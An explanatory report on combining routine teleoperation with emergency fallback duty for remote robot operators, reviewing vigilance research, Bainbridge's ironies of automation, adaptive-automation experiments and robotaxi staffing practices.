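# Combining routine teleoperation with emergency fallback duty in remote robot operations

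## Why a remote operator with little to do is a problem of job design

In remote robot operations, people at desks look after robots, vehicles or drones that run mostly by themselves. Many of these people have fallback duty, which means they must take over or help when a robot's autonomy fails. The better the robots work, the less these operators have to do, and an operator who has been idle for hours may handle a failure badly. One proposed solution is the blended job, in which the same person does both fallback duty and routine remote work.

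Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described its fallback shifts in a letter to US senator Edward Markey. Remote assistance specialists work twelve-hour day or night shifts in Coppell, Texas, or Pittsburgh. Company policy limits irrelevant conversation, personal devices and other distractions. When a truck meets something odd, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and a specialist looks at the scene and gives advice, then waits for the next request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly 43 cars per agent. A Waymo car that requests advice gets it within seconds on average.

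Outsiders cannot tell how quiet these shifts are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven self-driving companies it covers refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo did tell the senator in a letter that requests per mile have fallen materially and that staffing will change accordingly. If staffing falls as fast as the requests do, each agent stays as busy as before. An employer therefore partly decides how idle its agents are when it draws up the rota.

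*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated how busy one operator would be with ten robots practising object handling. It measured how long a person had to step in while one robot practised four different tasks, then scaled the result up to ten robots. The operator's utilisation, meaning the share of working time spent acting on the system rather than watching it, was between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent. At the low end, the operator would act for about five minutes an hour, at unpredictable times.

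### From driving the robot to waiting for it

Teleoperation means controlling a robot's movements directly from a distance. The operator's hands are busy throughout, and every command has a result the operator can see. Supervision means watching, or just being available, while the robot moves itself. An intervention is when a remote operator helps or takes over a robot that was running by itself. It can be slight, since Waymo's agents sometimes only check whether a cabin is clean. It can also amount to teleoperation. Tesla told the same senator in a letter that its operators may, as a last resort, drive a stuck car at no more than 10 mph.

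Intervention counts from different sources may therefore not be comparable. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts an intervention only when a robot cannot continue without outside help, either because it has exceeded a time limit or because someone has stopped it. Waymo's cars may request help even when they could proceed confidently without it, and they usually resolve the issue before an agent responds.

As a robot becomes more reliable, its operator's job shifts from teleoperation to supervision, sometimes within a single project. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised every practice run of a learning robot on three real tasks and could take over whenever its control model failed. Together, the operator and robot completed 98 per cent of 1,009 runs. The share of each run under human control generally fell from one round to the next, but the operator still had to be present the whole time.

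The kinds of calls that remain also change. According to Motional's letter, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. As the cars handle more of the common cases themselves, remote operators get less practice with them.

How operators wait for problems also matters. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. Operators watching feeds can miss an event altogether, while those alerted to it may still have to respond without knowing what led up to it.

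### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It focuses on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. In practice, the operator must check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, step in or call someone more experienced.

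Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with the fewest possible actions and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Diagnosis also becomes harder, because an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether strange behavior comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and unusual actions are necessary, so by her reasoning they should be more skilled and less loaded than average.

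Stepping in also takes knowledge. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice is not retained. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

She also described working storage, the operator's running picture of what the process is doing now and is about to do. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the plant. An operator who must act at once on an automated plant doesn't have that time and decides on minimal information.

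Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. The operator is therefore kept for the hard cases but loses the practice and current knowledge needed to handle them. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

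The argument rests on scattered studies, and the paper contains no experiment, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to software agents but do little to test it. They ask employers for rotation policies that protect attention and for ways of preserving skill.

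Unlike her plants, many remote robots can stop, and one person covers dozens of them, whereas her operators ran a single plant.

### Attention, current knowledge and skill

Routine work might preserve an operator's attention to the system, knowledge of its current state, or manual and diagnostic skill. One remedy may not restore all three, even though the operator Bainbridge describes loses them together.

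Attention has by far the largest literature. People detect fewer targets or respond more slowly the longer they monitor, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, which found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did not. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced missed targets and the slowing of responses. These results are evidence for treating a drowsy operator as a problem of job design rather than of character or hiring.

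Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation an open problem. A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at distinguishing them from non-signals, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stopped looking. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes the two main kinds of theory. Overload theories hold that monitoring is demanding and depletes limited mental resources, while underload theories hold that it demands so little that the mind wanders. Some routine work between calls ought to help if the underload theories are right, but it may deplete those resources further if the overload theories are right.

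Waiting also seems to do harm apart from the length of the shift. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge each significant change it made. The gaps between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after longer gaps, and their eye movements when disengaged differed from those associated with time on the task. The sample was small, and a gap of a minute and a half is very short compared with a night shift. Still, the result suggests that how often operators are called on matters as well as how long they have been working.

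Routine work may do little to preserve knowledge of the present state when there are 43 cars to a person. Nobody keeps track of any particular car, so the agent who takes a call has to work out the situation from scratch, using the camera views and whatever data the car sends. Routine work would perhaps preserve a general sense of the night, such as which roads are shut and which junction keeps causing the cars trouble. An operator with two or three robots on one site has much more of this knowledge to lose without routine work.

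Taking over from a robot well requires skill, and a human takeover does not always improve on the robot's own action. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people familiar with teleoperation supervise a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. Scored against a fully trained controller, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Knowing when to step in is also a skill. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a robot exploring simulated tunnels and to redirect it when they thought it was in trouble. Novices, intermediates and experts differed in when they intervened and in how they decided to. The Markey office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information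 from a remote agent. The agent was responding to a request from the car, so better vigilance alone might not have prevented the error.

A remedy for one of these losses can fail to address the others. May Mobility's letter describes ten minutes off for every 75 worked, which should help attention, according to the laboratory evidence, but gives operators no practice. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months, which may maintain their skill but doesn't keep them alert at four in the morning. Bainbridge's own example was the written log, long used to make operators look at their instruments, which can fail because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

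Routine work has the same limits. Checking cabins for litter keeps an operator awake and at the desk but gives little practice in finding a path around a crash scene. An operator who spends an hour driving one robot by hand stays in practice with that robot but isn't watching the others during that time.

### Blended designs and their rivals

The oldest blended design is the return to manual control, a planned period in which the operator does a task that the machine normally does. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, with simulator practice wherever that suggestion is "laughable". She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Adaptive automation is a more elaborate version, which passes tasks between machine and person during operation, either on a schedule or in response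 to a measured trigger. Much of it is meant to relieve busy operators, but it can also give them more to do. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that hand tasks back in quiet periods to prevent boredom, complacency and loss of skill. The review covers 14 empirical articles, 11 of them on cars or aerospace, and finds that the benefits depend on context and that too many handovers disrupt the operator. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, people caught more automation failures after a period of manual control.

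Another design rotates operators through teleoperated data collection, in which they control a robot through a task to produce recordings for training its control model. This is commercially attractive because the developer wants the recordings anyway. However, the training is meant to reduce the robot's need for help, and the falling share of human control in *Mulligan* shows this happening on a small scale. New tasks may or may not keep operators supplied with this work for years.

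The remaining option is to give operators routine remote tasks between emergencies. This depends on the tasks being interruptible, meaning that a person can drop them at once, without harm, when a robot needs help. An operator can safely stop checking a cabin partway through, for example, but not guiding a robot arm that is holding something breakable.

An employer whose remote operators have little to do might reasonably try other options first, such as pooling. A group of operators answers calls from a shared fleet, so calls reach each person more often and more evenly. At Waymo, an agent who finishes one request returns to a general pool for the next, which may come from any car. Bainbridge observed that operators who get frequent alarms gain plenty of experience through normal work, and pooling more robots per person provides that experience by making rescues routine. However, calls can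 coincide, and the low averages in *Reverse to Advance* don't limit how many alerts can occur at once. As a precaution, Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and will call in more of them or reduce the number of cars available.

Some operations split the job into specialised roles. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training many robots at once, a floor operator stays near the machines with a portable keyboard and can force any of them into takeover, and a teleoperator with a virtual-reality headset then drives it. Waymo reserves collisions, dealings with police and towing for a senior Event Response Team. Specialists get all the hard cases, which gives them more practice if there are enough cases to go round. If there are too few, the specialists become the operators with little to do.

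The robot can also stop safely and wait. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer wherever it is simple and cheap, and Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the road if no specialist replies. Stopping removes much of the time pressure that makes rusty skills and missing knowledge dangerous, but the robot still eventually needs a competent answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this approach assumes the vehicle can reach a safe spot without guidance, and there will be places where it cannot.

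Blending has costs that these alternatives partly avoid. Extra tasks add workload for a person who, on Bainbridge's reasoning, should be less loaded than average when the call comes. Switching tasks takes time even when the operator chooses when to switch. Someone halfway through a recording will often answer later than someone who was only waiting, which leaves the robot stuck for longer. Operators who divide their attention can also cover fewer robots. The number of robots per operator can be based on the people on watch or on everyone on the payroll, and Waymo's figure of 43 counts only those on watch. A company that takes people off watch to collect data could keep such a figure unchanged but still need to hire more people.

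## Experiments that return an automated task to the operator

The main experimental evidence for returning a task to manual control comes from aviation psychology in the 1990s, when researchers worried that automated cockpits were turning pilots into poor monitors. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people monitored an automated task better after doing it by hand for ten minutes. This supports blended jobs, but less strongly than it first appears, because the participants had plenty of hands-on work throughout the experiment.

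### The 1996 experiment

Participants used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a desktop flight simulator that shows several cockpit-like tasks on one screen. They did two of these by hand throughout. In the tracking task they kept a moving target in the middle of a window, and in the fuel task they switched pumps on and off to hold two tanks at a set level. Software did the third task, watching the engine gauges and correcting malfunctions. It sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants then had to catch.

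*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes how the gauges worked in an earlier experiment with the same tasks. Four pointers wobbled around the center of their scales, and sixteen times in ten minutes one of them shifted away from it. If the software caught the shift, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the right key. The software missed either two or seven of the sixteen shifts.

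The 1996 experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the software resumed. In another group, people took over only if their monitoring up to then had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the software handled the gauges throughout. All the groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups in which people took over caught significantly more afterwards.

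Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from a US Navy research program, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen non-pilots took part, or six per group if divided equally. They caught about 35 per cent of the failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had the task returned to them averaged about 62 per cent afterwards. Another paper in the collection reports 60 per cent for these groups in the first ten minutes after the return, against roughly 30 per cent for the controls.

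Automation resumed 50 minutes into a 90-minute experiment, so the researchers could observe the benefit for at most 40 minutes. It was already shrinking during that time, and they did not test whether any of it lasted until the next day.

The group that took over only when necessary did about as well as the group in which everyone took over. This is limited evidence for the value of measuring performance, because most people in the first group presumably missed the standard and had to take over too. The standard was catching 57 per cent of failures, and people were averaging about 35 per cent.

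Six people per group is very few, but Morrison's collection also reports the effect in experienced pilots. In one comparison, eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves and about 55 per cent when they were backing up the software. Pilots who had the task returned to them for ten minutes also did significantly better afterwards than pilots who did not.

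In a further experiment, people who were not pilots took back the gauge task twice, with the second return starting 30 minutes after the first. Their detection was significantly better overall after the returns than before. The researchers concluded that returns can sustain the benefit over long periods, and that a higher standard of monitoring requires more frequent returns. Two returns are limited evidence for these conclusions. If an operator on one of Aurora's twelve-hour shifts needed ten minutes of manual work in every thirty, that work would take up four hours of the shift.

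At least one later attempt to reproduce the gain failed. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) divided sixty people into five groups. Four groups took the monitoring task back halfway through, using either the original test battery or a newer version on one of two types of screen. The fifth used the original battery and never took the task back. Taking the task back made no significant difference, even though Mouloua co-wrote both this paper and the 1996 one. An experiment with about a dozen controls can easily miss a modest effect, but this one should have had a fair chance of detecting a near-doubling. Monitoring did differ significantly between the two versions of the battery, so how a failure looks on the screen may matter more than whether the operator has recently done the task by hand.

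An employer could reasonably try returns on this evidence, but should not count on them.

### Busy hands and poor monitoring

The people who missed two thirds of the failures were steering a target and managing fuel throughout. They were in effect already combining active work with monitoring, and the active work did not keep them attentive to the gauges.

In an earlier experiment described in Morrison's collection, people caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they checked the gauges by hand, but only about 32 per cent when they acted as backup for the software. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes and was especially large when they had other manual tasks to do.

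Hands-on work at one task seems to have drawn attention away from the automated one. The benefit in 1996 came from returning the automated task itself to the operator. A robot operator who spends an hour checking cabins or recording demonstrations might stay awake but watch the fleet no better, or even worse. This is probably the most important lesson from these experiments for anyone designing a blended job, though the researchers were not studying that question.

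The comparison is limited because the participants' three tasks ran at the same time and competed for their visual attention. An operator who does routine work only while nothing needs watching, and drops it when a robot calls for help, has a less severe version of this problem.

### Why ten minutes by hand might help

One explanation is that returning the task refreshes the operator's knowledge of it. Someone monitoring the gauges by hand deals with every malfunction, including those the software would have caught, and sees the pointer jump back after each correct response. This reminds them what a fault looks like and how often faults happen. The explanation is close to Bainbridge's argument that people learn a process by acting on it.

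Returning the task to the operator may also simply break the monotony. Interruptions of 30 seconds helped in the early vigilance experiments, and a ten-minute change of duties is a much longer interruption.

The third possibility is that people come to trust the software less. Researchers use "complacency" to mean the habit of checking a machine too little because one assumes it is working. After ten minutes of handling repeated malfunctions, a person may be slower to assume that.

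The 1996 design cannot separate these explanations because returning the task to the operator introduced all the proposed causes at once. Researchers would have needed one group that rested for ten minutes, another that did an unrelated manual task, and a third that learned the software's failure rate without taking over the task.

Detection was low throughout the first 40 minutes of the experiment, which included the change from the first session to the second. If participants had a pause between those sessions, it did not improve detection as the return to manual control did. The return was also not much of a rest, since it added a third manual task to the other two. Monotony therefore looks like the weakest explanation, although nobody has ruled it out.

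The evidence for trust is better. In their second experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults back up the same gauge-watching software for 100 minutes. For some of them, the software caught the same share of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, while for the others it alternated between catching nine and fourteen of the sixteen malfunctions in a block. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable software were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with the constant software were still doing poorly, and it made no difference whether the share it caught was high or low.

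None of these people had taken the gauges back. It seems that people can monitor well without returning to manual control as long as they have a reason to doubt the machine. Doubt would therefore have been enough in 1996, but this does not show that the return to manual control produced it.

In the last 20 minutes of the same experiment, the software failed completely. People who were used to software that performed consistently did better once it stopped catching anything, but they never caught up with the others. Operators who have become complacent may therefore do worse in a major breakdown as well as in the small failures before it.

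The explanation matters because the remedies differ in how much time they take. If returning the task works by lowering operators' trust in the automation, an employer could instead stage an occasional fake failure, which takes seconds. If it works by breaking monotony, a rest might do as well, or one of the attention alerts that researchers have tried on people supervising drones. Operators need to do the task themselves only if it works by refreshing their knowledge.

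### Deciding when control changes hands

The simplest rule is to return the task at a set time. The 1996 group in which everyone took over followed this rule, although the researchers called the method "model-based" because they had predicted that monitoring would be poor by that point. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, describes a scheduled design by Kaber and Endsley, who added intervals of adaptive automation to a simulated control task. How much people got done depended mainly on the level of automation, but the intervals significantly improved their performance on a second, monitoring task. Johnson attributes this to the automation freeing people to notice events they would otherwise have missed. On that explanation, the benefit came from relieving people of work, which is of limited use to an operator with nothing to do.

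Handing a task back after a short period of automation seems to do no harm. In the first of their two experiments, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 young adults complete four cycles of ten minutes of manual control, ten of automation and ten more of manual control. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though this advantage faded with practice, and they did the returned task about as well as before. Ten minutes is probably too short to lose a skill, so the experiment is weak evidence about an operator who has not driven a robot for a month.

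Switching can also happen too often. In an experiment from Morrison's collection, people could hand the tracking task to the computer for two minutes at a time, and they did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In other sessions, the computer imposed the pattern of switches that another participant had chosen. Performance got worse as the number of switches rose. Automation also slightly worsened performance overall, though less so when people chose for themselves. These results were preliminary, and people may have switched more often because they were already struggling.

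There is little evidence that returning a task when an operator performs poorly works better than returning it on a schedule, though it avoids interrupting operators who monitor well. A follow-up in Morrison's collection compared a scheduled return, a forced return for anyone who caught less than 57 per cent of failures, and a return that such people could refuse. Early results showed no clear advantage for any of the three. According to Johnson, experiments by Sauer and colleagues found that people sometimes felt a heavier workload and more fatigue and anxiety when their performance triggered the switch than when events or they themselves triggered it. This may be because people feel they are being corrected.

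A more basic difficulty with using performance as the trigger in remote operations is that it can only be measured if the automation fails often enough. In the simulator, the software failed every few minutes, so 40 minutes were enough to estimate how well somebody was monitoring. An employer whose robots fail unannounced only once a week would have almost nothing to measure and would have to plant failures. If the trust explanation is right, the planted failures might have the same effect as returning the task.

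#### Brain signals

Brain signals avoid the need for mistakes, since a computer can read them whether or not anything is happening. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used the same test battery with electrodes on the scalp. From the power of the signal in three frequency bands, theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 22 Hz), they calculated an engagement index:

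engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

A higher index means the person is more engaged. The computer recalculated the index every two seconds from the latest 20 seconds of signal. To keep engagement steady, it switched the tracking task to manual when engagement fell and to automatic when engagement rose.

Forty students took part, and the researchers analysed data from 36. Half had their own brain signals controlling the switches. Each of the others received the same switches as a partner from the first half. This is a clever control because both halves did the same amount of manual tracking and differed only in whether their own brain signals set its timing.

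The timing of the switches made little difference. Over three 15-minute trials, people whose own signals set the switches did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload from people whose switches were set by a partner's signals. The first group caught 87 per cent of the gauge failures and the second caught 77 per cent, a difference in the direction the researchers hoped for but one that could easily be chance. The exception was that people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse than less complacent people when asked what the other displays had been showing, but only if a partner's signals set the switches.

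An employer who knows roughly how much manual work operators need may therefore lose little by scheduling it at fixed times. Operators on a fixed schedule also don't have to wear electrodes.

#### The operator's own choice

In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues had another forty students do the same tasks and again analysed 36. Half could press the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds, as often as they liked. The other half had no control over the automation, which followed a partner's pattern of switches.

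The people with the choice had a higher average error score in fuel management (183, against 128 for the people without it) and rated their workload higher (73, against 61). The researchers argue that deciding when to ask for help is itself a task and takes attention from the others. When they compared the two experiments, workload was about 20 per cent lower for people whose brain signals triggered the switching than for people who switched by hand, and performance did not differ significantly.

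The ten-second limit considerably weakens this result. The researchers based it on the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment, and they acknowledge that it may have been the wrong length. Ten seconds of relief may not be worth the effort of pressing a key, and people choosing when to start a half-hour stint of driving would face a much smaller burden.

Fatigue is a more serious objection to letting operators choose when to automate. In a 100-minute experiment in Morrison's collection, people could automate the tracking task during two 20-minute periods. They used automation for an average of 280 seconds in the first period and 168 in the second, although people varied so much that the fall was not statistically significant. Fuel errors more than doubled from the first period to the second. In the first period, the people with the largest errors used automation the most,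 but in the second, when people were tired, those with large errors seldom used it.

All of these people were choosing when to give a task away. A remote operator in a quiet period has to decide when to take one back, and people's inclinations may be more useful for that decision. Most of the students who could automate tracking kept it on manual about 93 per cent of the time, and Bainbridge's night operators, who switched to manual when unsupervised, seem to have shared this preference for manual control. But a tired operator may be as bad at judging the need for practice as the need for relief, so returning tasks on a schedule seems the safer default, perhaps with some freedom to move a return by an hour.

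### Adding automation when performance falls

Research on adaptive automation has also helped operators in the opposite way, by taking work away from them, as in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). That study is closer to robot operations than the cockpit experiments are, but its participants had far too much to do.

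Sixteen young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle. In each mission, they had to identify twenty targets seen from the aircraft, with six seconds for each, deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle, and answer radio messages. An icon on the map also moved without warning eight times per mission, and participants were supposed to press a key when they noticed it.

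Each person flew missions under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than two of the first four map changes.

In the second half of the mission, people noticed 22.6 per cent of map changes in the manual condition, 42.9 per cent in the static condition and 57.8 per cent in the adaptive condition. They rated their workload at 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100, respectively. They answered questions about the state of the mission much better with either form of automation than without it.

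The advantage of automation over no automation is convincing, but the advantage of adaptive over static automation is puzzling. The software took over in 60 of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition, and in those missions people received the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The trigger made a difference in only four missions, which can hardly explain a gap of 15 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to giving help only when it is needed, but on these numbers the cause is unclear.

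In 1996, researchers responded to people missing things by giving a task back to them, while in 2009, researchers responded to the same symptom by taking a task away. Each response was sensible for its own problem. But if an employer used the 2009 rule on a quiet night shift, a drowsy operator who missed an event would be left with even less to do.

In principle, one system could both take over tasks when an operator is overloaded and return them when work is slow. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping workload within a proper range, with automation reduced in quiet periods because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. Such a system would have to distinguish misses caused by overload from those caused by boredom, which it cannot do from a count of misses alone. In remote operations, the employer can often tell the cause from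 the number of calls in the past hour.

### What the 2025 review found

Johnson pools 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. The effects are in Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Pooled effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
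|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider, not given |

Triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by triggers based on events. Triggers based on performance had the weakest and least consistent effects. These results favour state-based triggers more than the brain-signal experiment did. Johnson recommends that systems explain each change of control and let the operator override it quickly.

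These averages treat adding automation for busy people and returning tasks to idle ones as the same intervention. The largest effect, a reduction in workload, may therefore be evidence for adding automation rather than for returning tasks, which is meant to make a bored operator more alert, not to reduce workload. The review also covers studies only from 2000 onward, so it leaves out the 1996 experiment.

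Johnson's numbers are open to doubt. The paper does not list the 35 studies, and it has only 22 references, some of which are theoretical works or reviews. Two of the references have links with a tag indicating that they came from ChatGPT. The results may still be right, but other researchers cannot easily check them.

None of the studies in the review measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two had people do the task manually afterwards. In one, people who had used adaptive automation did no better or worse than people who had used fixed automation. In the other, their manual performance declined slightly. Preserving skill is one of the main reasons for returning tasks to operators, but the review contains almost no experimental evidence that this works.

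### From engine gauges to robots

Most participants in these experiments were students or other young adults who had learned the tasks that day. Pilots with cockpit experience showed the same pattern, which makes this less worrying, but they were also new to this particular job. Nobody tested people who had watched the same gauges for months, whose attention an employer would expect to be worst.

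The sessions were also short. If an operator had a single ten-minute return in a twelve-hour shift, a benefit lasting 40 minutes would cover less than 6 per cent of the rest of the shift. Returns would have to be frequent to help much, and no one knows whether the tenth return of a night helps as much as the first or becomes another chore.

The failures were far more frequent than they would be in a working fleet. In the 1992 version, the software missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes. There is some evidence that people monitor less well when failures are rarer. In the second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people caught 91 per cent of failures when the software missed 35 per cent of the faults, but 80 per cent when it missed only 10 per cent. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues found no such effect over the range of reliability they tested. Neither experiment provides much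 evidence about failures that happen once a week, because a 90-minute experiment is too short to study them.

Another difference is that the 1996 participants had to spot failures that set off no alarm, while a remote specialist at Aurora or Waymo mostly answers requests from the vehicle, which are easy to notice. Better detection helps people who watch camera feeds, and it helps when a robot doesn't detect its own fault. It does little when an agent notices a request at once but gives bad advice, as seems to have happened with the Waymo car and the school bus.

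In the 1996 experiment, monitoring the gauges by hand was also nearly the same activity as backing up the software. In both cases people looked for a stray pointer and pressed a key, so ten minutes of manual monitoring gave them concentrated practice at the fallback task. Driving a robot by hand is a different activity from recognising that it is in trouble. Manual driving may well preserve driving skill, and airline pilots hope for a similar benefit when they fly by hand on ordinary flights, but the experiment is not evidence for that.

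Where operators work by answering robots' requests, a closer equivalent would be to have them decide some cases that the robots could have settled alone. Waymo's cars already send such requests but usually act before the answer arrives. If the cars waited a little longer when it was safe, Waymo's agents would regularly practise the judgement they need in harder cases. This would delay the passenger by some seconds, and nobody seems to have tested whether the practice improves the agents' advice.

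Finally, the gauges were easy to hand over. Participants had a warning before the software resumed, and in the 1992 version any undetected fault corrected itself after ten seconds. An operator taking over a truck on a motorway or a robot arm holding a part must first find out what it is doing, and a clumsy handover made for practice could disrupt a task that was going well. Handovers are still a research problem even in aviation. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-year US Army project about how handovers, and the information pilots receive about the automation, affect workload, awareness and trust.

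An employer can reduce the danger by returning control only when a robot is stationary or moving slowly, but someone still has to watch the other robots. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack tested 48 people on a recent version of the same battery, with a tracking task whose automation failed half the time. When people followed instructions to put tracking first, they steered more accurately in the first two seconds after taking over than when they treated all the tasks equally. But they also caught fewer gauge faults, an average of 4.7 instead of 5.4, and answered fewer radio calls. An operator who drives one robot by hand while responsible for a dozen is in a similar position, so someone else should probably watch the rest.

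## Four-hour drone supervision experiments with very little to do

People in the cockpit experiments always had something to do by hand, so those experiments are poor models of an operator who waits for hours. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer by asking volunteers to supervise simulated drones for four hours with almost no required work. Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), describes the first of these experiments, and a journal article by Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), also reports it.

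The volunteers created extra work for themselves, and one nearly won despite spending much of the session arguing about politics. Both results are encouraging for jobs that combine routine teleoperation with emergency fallback duty, although the experiment did not test such jobs.

### A fleet that plans for itself

Each volunteer was responsible for four simulated vehicles: a boat, a fixed-wing aircraft and two helicopters, one of them armed. The vehicles had to find moving targets on a map, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Volunteers marked places to search and planning software decided which vehicle would go, but volunteers could not steer the vehicles themselves. The software occasionally proposed a new schedule for the whole fleet, which the volunteer could accept or edit. Volunteers also labelled each target the vehicles found, answered chat messages from a command center and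 approved missile launches.

Earlier volunteers had used the same software for ten-minute missions with ten targets. Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their speed, so that crossing the map took almost an hour. Hart also hid only four targets, which could be found only one at a time, as each became available an hour after the last. The software prompted volunteers to review the schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

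Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, each with a separate fleet. Because of software failures, only 30 had complete data, and their average age was 23. Everyone had a spare screen with internet access and could read, eat, use a phone or talk to the others. Participants received $125 each, and the best scorer also received a $250 gift card.

Hart used video to sort each person's time into three states. Attention was directed when the person only watched or used the interface, divided when they watched it while doing something else, such as eating, and distracted when they ignored it. On average, people were directed for 34 per cent of the session, divided for 22 per cent and distracted for 44 per cent, though distraction ranged from 7 to 79 per cent between individuals. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

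Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two views of the display's role in this kind of decline. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of agency. Warm and colleagues think automation makes a decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns operators into monitors. The MIT volunteers could start a search or change the schedule at any time, but their attention still fell. This slightly favours Warm's view, although watching a drone take an hour to cross a map would be dull on any display.

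### Work that nobody asked for

On average, the compulsory tasks gave volunteers a utilisation of 1.87 per cent, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Their actual utilisation was 11.4 per cent, or about 27 minutes, because they also ordered extra searches, reopened the schedule and edited the labels on targets they had already identified. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives the required figure as 5 per cent, but that was the utilisation planned for the least busy group, not the measured figure.

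Hart concludes that people tend towards a common level of activity, because total utilisation was about the same however often the software prompted them. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because required utilisation was 2.41 per cent in the busiest group and 1.58 per cent in the least busy, a difference of only two minutes over the whole session. Total utilisation ranged from about 5 to 18 per cent between individuals, so a two-minute difference between groups would have been very hard to detect. It is much clearer that people did more than they had to, since even the least active person did over twice the average requirement.

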